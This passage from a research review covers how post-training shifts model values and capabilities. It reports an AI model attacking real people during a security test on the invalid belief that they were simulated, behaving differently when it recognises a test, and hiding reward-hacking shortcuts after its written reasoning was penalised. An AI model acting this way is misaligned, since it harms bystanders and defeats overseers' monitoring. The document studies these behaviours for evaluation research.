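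Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what a model works out. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. If a model rarely writes that it suspects a test, that is therefore weaker evidence than before that it hasn't recognised one.

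Anthropic has also looked inside the model, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

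Test recognition can also accompany worse behaviour. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

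Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

#### Checks on test recognition

More realistic tests reduce the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. In one set of coding tests, four leading models from 2025 were barely better than chance at telling the tests from ordinary use. Later models may do better, and a model that can't classify transcripts on request might still react to something unusual in a test.

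Another approach is to change what a model believes about the test. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) used extra training to make claims about monitoring more believable to models, then compared how the models behaved when told that monitoring was on or off. The gap in behavior between the two conditions widened by 24 to 68 percentage points in the configurations they highlight. This gap helps separate a changed belief from a general change in behavior.

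These models were special cases, because the researchers had instructed them to conceal a goal or, in one case, used a model trained to seek rewards. They first tried 13 ordinary open-weight models, and none reliably hid bad behaviour from a test. Finding no gap also doesn't prove that a model has nothing to hide. The extra training often damaged the models' reasoning until the researchers added a step to protect it, and that damage could itself look like a value or capability shift.

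The developer in the running example could measure flattery in both tests and real conversations, before and after training. If the rate falls from 40% to 13% in both, test recognition is a poor explanation for the fall. Measurements from real conversations are less precise than those from tests, because real users don't record what they hoped to hear and may ask for different things after the model changes.

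### A penalty that fell on written reasoning

Training can also change the evidence that a developer uses to judge a model. Google described an example in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts on tasks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work.

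*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the terms the model used, fell by 61%. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the model's reasoning might have concluded that it had come to value honest work.

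Suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the 26% rise reflects their true number:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, the number of mentioned shortcuts fell by about 10%, far less than the 61% drop in the terms, while the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

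Google also did a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout training. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning, rather than further training in general, caused the model to mention them less in the other run.

OpenAI researchers found a related problem in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfies a monitor can improve its behaviour when the pressure is light. Under stronger pressure, the models in the study kept taking shortcuts but stopped revealing their intention to do so.

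A developer can reduce this problem by keeping written reasoning out of the reward and judging the finished work separately. In the flattery example, the developer would grade the replies users see, regardless of what the model wrote beforehand about pleasing them. Even with an accurate count of flattering replies, the developer would not know why the model wrote fewer of them.

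## What studies of post-training have found to change

Several research groups have compared copies of a model from different points in post-training, looking at the opinions they express or the abilities they keep. Most wanted to know what changes and when. Few chose controls to separate value shifts from capability shifts, but some of their designs still help separate the two.

### Positions on contested questions

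Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions that call for a judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic and calculated two measures for each stage of training:

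- drift magnitude = probability of a stance at the end of the stage − its probability at the start
- drift time = the share of the stage's training steps needed to come within the margin of error of the highest or lowest probability reached

In one study, researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. On questions about immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

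Part of any change from a base model comes from learning to answer questions at all. Comparing the two fine-tuned copies avoids this problem, since both had learned to answer and they still took different positions. But a model trained on WildChat may become more neutral without its values changing, because the answers there come from GPT-3.5, which often refused or avoided taking sides, and the model can copy that habit.

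The researchers next trained the models on two widely used preference datasets, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), PPO (the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback) and SimPO, a method similar to DPO. They describe the resulting changes as minimal. That description fits the results for abortion, where PPO raised support by 0.05, better than those for climate change, where PPO raised it by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. The researchers suspected that the effects were small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets often differ in style or tone but take the same position.

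To test this, they made 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite positions. They trained one copy of each model to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. For the small Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, the answers on immigration changed as follows:

| Method | Change in support when trained to support | Change in opposition when trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|
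| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |

The two copies were trained on the same text with opposite labels, so general damage can't explain why DPO moved them in opposite directions. DPO therefore changed which position the models favour stating, although that position may not predict what a model does when it has to choose.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from fine-tuning, because it penalises departures from the starting model. But in models fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO training towards opposition raised opposing answers by 0.16 to 0.54, depending on the topic. These results don't fit the conclusion well. The paper gives identical figures for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

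### Earlier preferences that survive later training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the opinions in the training data more finely. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the data, in steps of 10 percentage points. On the questions the data covered, the models usually ended up more one-sided than the data.

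The 11 versions served the same purpose as sham-trained copies. Training changed scores on eight general benchmarks, but the changes did not vary systematically with the mix of opinions in the data. It therefore seems that training in general changed the models' abilities, while the opinions changed their preferences.

The researchers then tried to remove preferences from 11 versions of a Llama model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought all of them close to an even split, while DPO on balanced data left them near where they had started. DPO brought a strongly partisan model back to the middle only when the other side had a clear majority in the data.

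Even when later training reversed a preference, the old one could return easily. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models again on answers that contradicted their current preference. Among models with three stages of training, those whose preference had changed from Republican to Democratic switched away from the Democratic answer on 83% of the questions where they had given it, compared with 28% for models that had favoured Democrats all along. Models that give similar answers can therefore respond very differently to the same further training.

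*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that behaviours Tülu 3 models learned during supervised fine-tuning generally persisted through later training stages. Those stages strengthened some behaviours and weakened others, in no pattern the researchers could predict.

Preferences can also spread through training data on unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues had their opinionated models answer questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' opinions shifted towards those of the model that wrote their training data. A developer should therefore not use the trained model to write data for a sham-trained copy, because the data could carry the value it is meant to leave out.

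### Value rankings and refusals

Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published its checkpoints and training data. In 2026, researchers tested its 7-billion-parameter version after each training stage with 43,960 requests that each set two values against each other. A judge model rated how strongly each reply favoured either value, and the researchers used these ratings to rank 265 values.

Safety-related values, such as sensitivity to trauma and suitability for a user's age, rose in the ranking during supervised fine-tuning. They fell during DPO, while values such as luxury and goal orientation rose. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had little effect on the ranking.

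Much of this may reflect a single tendency to refuse. For some values, the highest-scoring reply was consistently a refusal, so a model that refuses less will score lower on many of them at once. The researchers therefore wrote a second set of requests and scoring guides designed to avoid refusals. On this set, changes in the ranking were less closely related to refusal, but still related. The model may have become less cautious in general, or a refusal rule may have weakened, and neither requires separate changes to dozens of values.

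A capability shift could also explain a drop in refusals. Recognising a dangerous request takes some skill, and a model that had become worse at it would refuse less often. Asking the model which requests are dangerous would help to test this.

Two further experiments show that the labels on preference data don't determine the outcome. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a sample of the DPO data, safety values rose clearly, whereas the original labels had produced smaller and less consistent changes. In another run, the preferred answer was the safer of the two, but the model still became less safe. The researchers think this happened because even the preferred answers were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. This is a reason for developers to compare preference data with the model's own replies before training.

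### Fitting weights to polite speech

The studies so far infer values from what a model says about a topic. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, instead estimated how much weight models give to competing aims. They used a model of politeness that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the language model picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The equations are:

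score(reply) = ω_inf × information + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × presentation

P(reply) ∝ e^(α × score(reply))

- Information is higher when the listener is more likely to infer the true number of stars.
- Kindness is the average number of stars the listener will infer.
- Presentation is higher when the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. A separate number, φ, describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.
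- α measures how consistently the speaker picks the replies with the highest scores.

Estimating α separately from the weights makes it possible to distinguish a change in values from more random choices. If there are only two replies to a one-star cake and presentation doesn't matter, the blunt reply might score −0.3 for information and 1.4 for kindness, and the vague one −1.2 and 2.4. With weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness, and α at 3, the speaker is blunt 73% of the time. Changing the weights to 0.4 and 0.6 reduces this to 33%. Lowering α to 1 instead reduces it to 58%, and lowering α further makes the choices more random but can't bring the rate below 50%.

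As a control, Murthy and colleagues also asked each model whether a speaker who gave the cake a certain number of stars thought it was, for example, "not amazing". They used the answers to work out how the model understood each reply. Otherwise, a model that misunderstood a reply could seem to have unusual values.

One study compared eight training runs, which combined two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets and two training methods. The weight the models gave to different values changed most in the first quarter of preference training. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, increased the weight on information. Training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness, increased the weight on kindness. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did with either dataset, so the starting model seems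 to have mattered more than the preference data.

Murthy and colleagues also proposed a pattern for sycophancy, in which the speaker gives high weight to presenting itself as kind but little to being informative or being kind. Commercial models showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. The researchers have not yet tested for it in models trained to be sycophantic.

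A developer could fit these weights before and after training a model not to flatter. If the weight on information rises while α and the model's understanding of the replies stay the same, that is fairly direct evidence of a value shift. The method relies on the normative assumption that the speaker tends to choose higher-scoring replies. Some versions of the question ask what another person would say, and a model could answer those by describing how people usually behave.

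### Why the studies disagree about preference training

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on standard data changed stated positions fairly little, while the polite-speech study by Murthy and colleagues and the Olmo study found clearer changes at that stage. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things, although Bhatia and Murthy used the same two preference datasets. Training on pairs of answers that differ in tone but agree about immigration is unlikely to change a model's position on immigration, but it can easily change how the model tells someone that their cake is bad.

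The Olmo ranking depends heavily on refusals, which can become rarer without any change in the model's stated opinions. In Berg and Kaiser's zone test, which involves neither opinions nor refusals, the effect of steering on choice also appeared mainly during DPO. The claim that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values is therefore best supported for stated positions, and only when the preference data doesn't contrast those positions.

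### Comparing training with a prompt

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used DPO to train eight open models on each of 15 values, including honesty, empathy, creativity and deception. They drew the training pairs from existing preference datasets, choosing pairs in which only one answer expressed the value and always treating that answer as the preferred one. They also tried simply telling the model to express the value. These are the average percentages of replies that expressed the intended value:

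| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

The instruction-tuned model could already express these values when prompted, and training hardly changed how often it did so unprompted. Prompting did not change the base model's responses before training, but it did afterwards. DPO may therefore have made the base model better at following instructions, which would be a capability shift, as well as making it favour the value.

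The researchers measured side effects with the prompt and the training together, so we can't tell which caused them. All 15 versions used more empathetic and validating language, including the one for honesty. Because this happened whatever the value, it probably came from something the versions share, such as the style of the preferred answers. Empathy was by far the most common of the 15 values in the original datasets. Training a model to be candid could make it more validating in the same way.

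Refusals of harmful requests became more common with the values of honesty, empathy and legality, and less common with violence and deception. The creativity version refused such requests even less often than the violence and deception versions.

Arora and colleagues report almost no change on benchmarks of school mathematics and general knowledge. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed more and rose in the instruction-tuned models trained for honesty. TruthfulQA is a poor control task for honesty because training could raise a model's score by increasing its knowledge or the weight it gives to accuracy.

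### Abilities and defaults after specialised training

Post-training can also change behaviour that the developer did not intend to alter. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) divided a model's behaviour into what it can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. They trained seven instruction-tuned models of up to 80 billion parameters on mixtures of general and specialised data for law or medicine, then compared each model with its original version on 30 benchmarks.

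Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest changes. These are the results for the Llama models trained on the legal mixture, relative to the originals:

| Group | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Can | Knowledge and skills | −4.3% |
| Can | Reasoning | −8.2% |
| Can | Performance in other languages | −29.4% |
| Will | Coverage of relevant information | −14.1% |
| Will | Length and detail of replies | −35.8% |
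| How | Following instructions | −13.5% |
| How | Consistency over several turns | −16.6% |

General knowledge benchmarks can miss such changes. After training on the legal mixture, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a difficult exam benchmark but 16.4% lower on tests in other languages.

The division into "can" and "will" closely matches the one between capability and value, but the measurements don't fully separate the two. The Llama models also wrote 13.6% fewer reasoning steps after fine-tuning. A model that has learned to be brief may score lower on reasoning even if it can still solve the problems when asked to work at length. Evaluators could test this by asking for detailed working and checking whether the scores recover.

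When DPO followed fine-tuning, the Llama models' coverage of relevant information rose from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it, and their deficit in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. The models may have kept much of the underlying ability, but the DPO data contained 126,000 examples, enough to teach some of it again. DPO alone caused milder changes, though it made the Llama models refuse unsafe requests 7.1% less, in the same direction as the Olmo result.

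Thede and colleagues also replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general training data. This reduced some losses and increased others, so the legal material was not the main cause.

### One-letter answers to safety questions

Damage to a model can look like a change in its safety values. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on several harmless tasks, then gave them 1,840 questions asking for unsafe help. One task was ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions that the models had to answer with a single letter.

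The Qwen model with 4 billion parameters improved from 78% to 87% on the science questions. On the safety questions, the share of its replies that an automated judge marked as harmful rose from 27% to 49%. Some of this increase may reflect judging errors rather than a greater willingness to help with harmful requests. When the researchers read replies from models trained in this way, they found that many were a single letter, which the judge had often marked as unsafe although it helps no one.

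The researchers call this a lack of capability, but it might only be a habit of answering every question with a letter. A recovery test could start by clearly instructing the model to answer in full sentences. If it then wrote coherent replies, its writing ability would be intact, and the evaluators could judge which requests it would help with.

More coherent replies can also be hard to score. As training progressed, a small Llama model trained on general instructions gave harmful replies less often but complied with unsafe requests more often. A larger Llama model trained on school mathematics ended up safer than its original version on one safety benchmark and less safe on another.

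Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and high values often indicate incoherent writing. They also suggest putting safety questions into the format that the model was trained on. A flattery grader needs a similar check, since a model that answered every essay with "B" would show no flattery and might be mistaken for a candid one.

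### Can't or won't

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tried to separate the two kinds of shift directly. They used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism against collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then tested them in three ways:

- **Default.** The model chooses an action with no guidance.
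- **Steering.** The prompt describes one side and tells the model to choose accordingly.
- **Recognition.** The prompt describes one side and asks which action matches it.

The recognition test is a closely matched control because its prompt differs from the steering prompt only in what it asks the model to do. The researchers call it a "won't" failure when a model recognises the matching action but doesn't choose it, and a "can't" failure when it doesn't recognise the action either.

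Supervised fine-tuning quickly made the models choose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of training. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. Recognition usually fell at a similar rate, so most of these failures counted as "can't".

That label may overstate the loss, because a model has to distinguish the two sides to pick the favoured side's action on almost every new question. The instruction seems to have stopped affecting the model's answer. A model with a strong habit of picking the favoured action would also fail the recognition test, because the test uses the same two actions. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both sides correctly, so guessing would give a score of about 25%. The final Llama models scored near zero, which suggests that they consistently chose the wrong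 answer rather than being unable to tell the actions apart.

Two other results support this interpretation. Some models that no longer chose the opposing action could still argue for that side in their own words, although they too lost this ability with further training. The researchers also briefly trained the final Llama models on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steering both rose from near zero to more than 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. This fast recovery suggests that much of the ability had survived. Dierking and colleagues caution that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so the models may simply have transferred what they learned from one to the other.

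A developer could ask the model in the running example to write a flattering review, and separately ask it which of two reviews is more flattering. If the model fails both tests, the developer should not conclude that it has lost the skill until they have repeated the tests in a format that the training never used.
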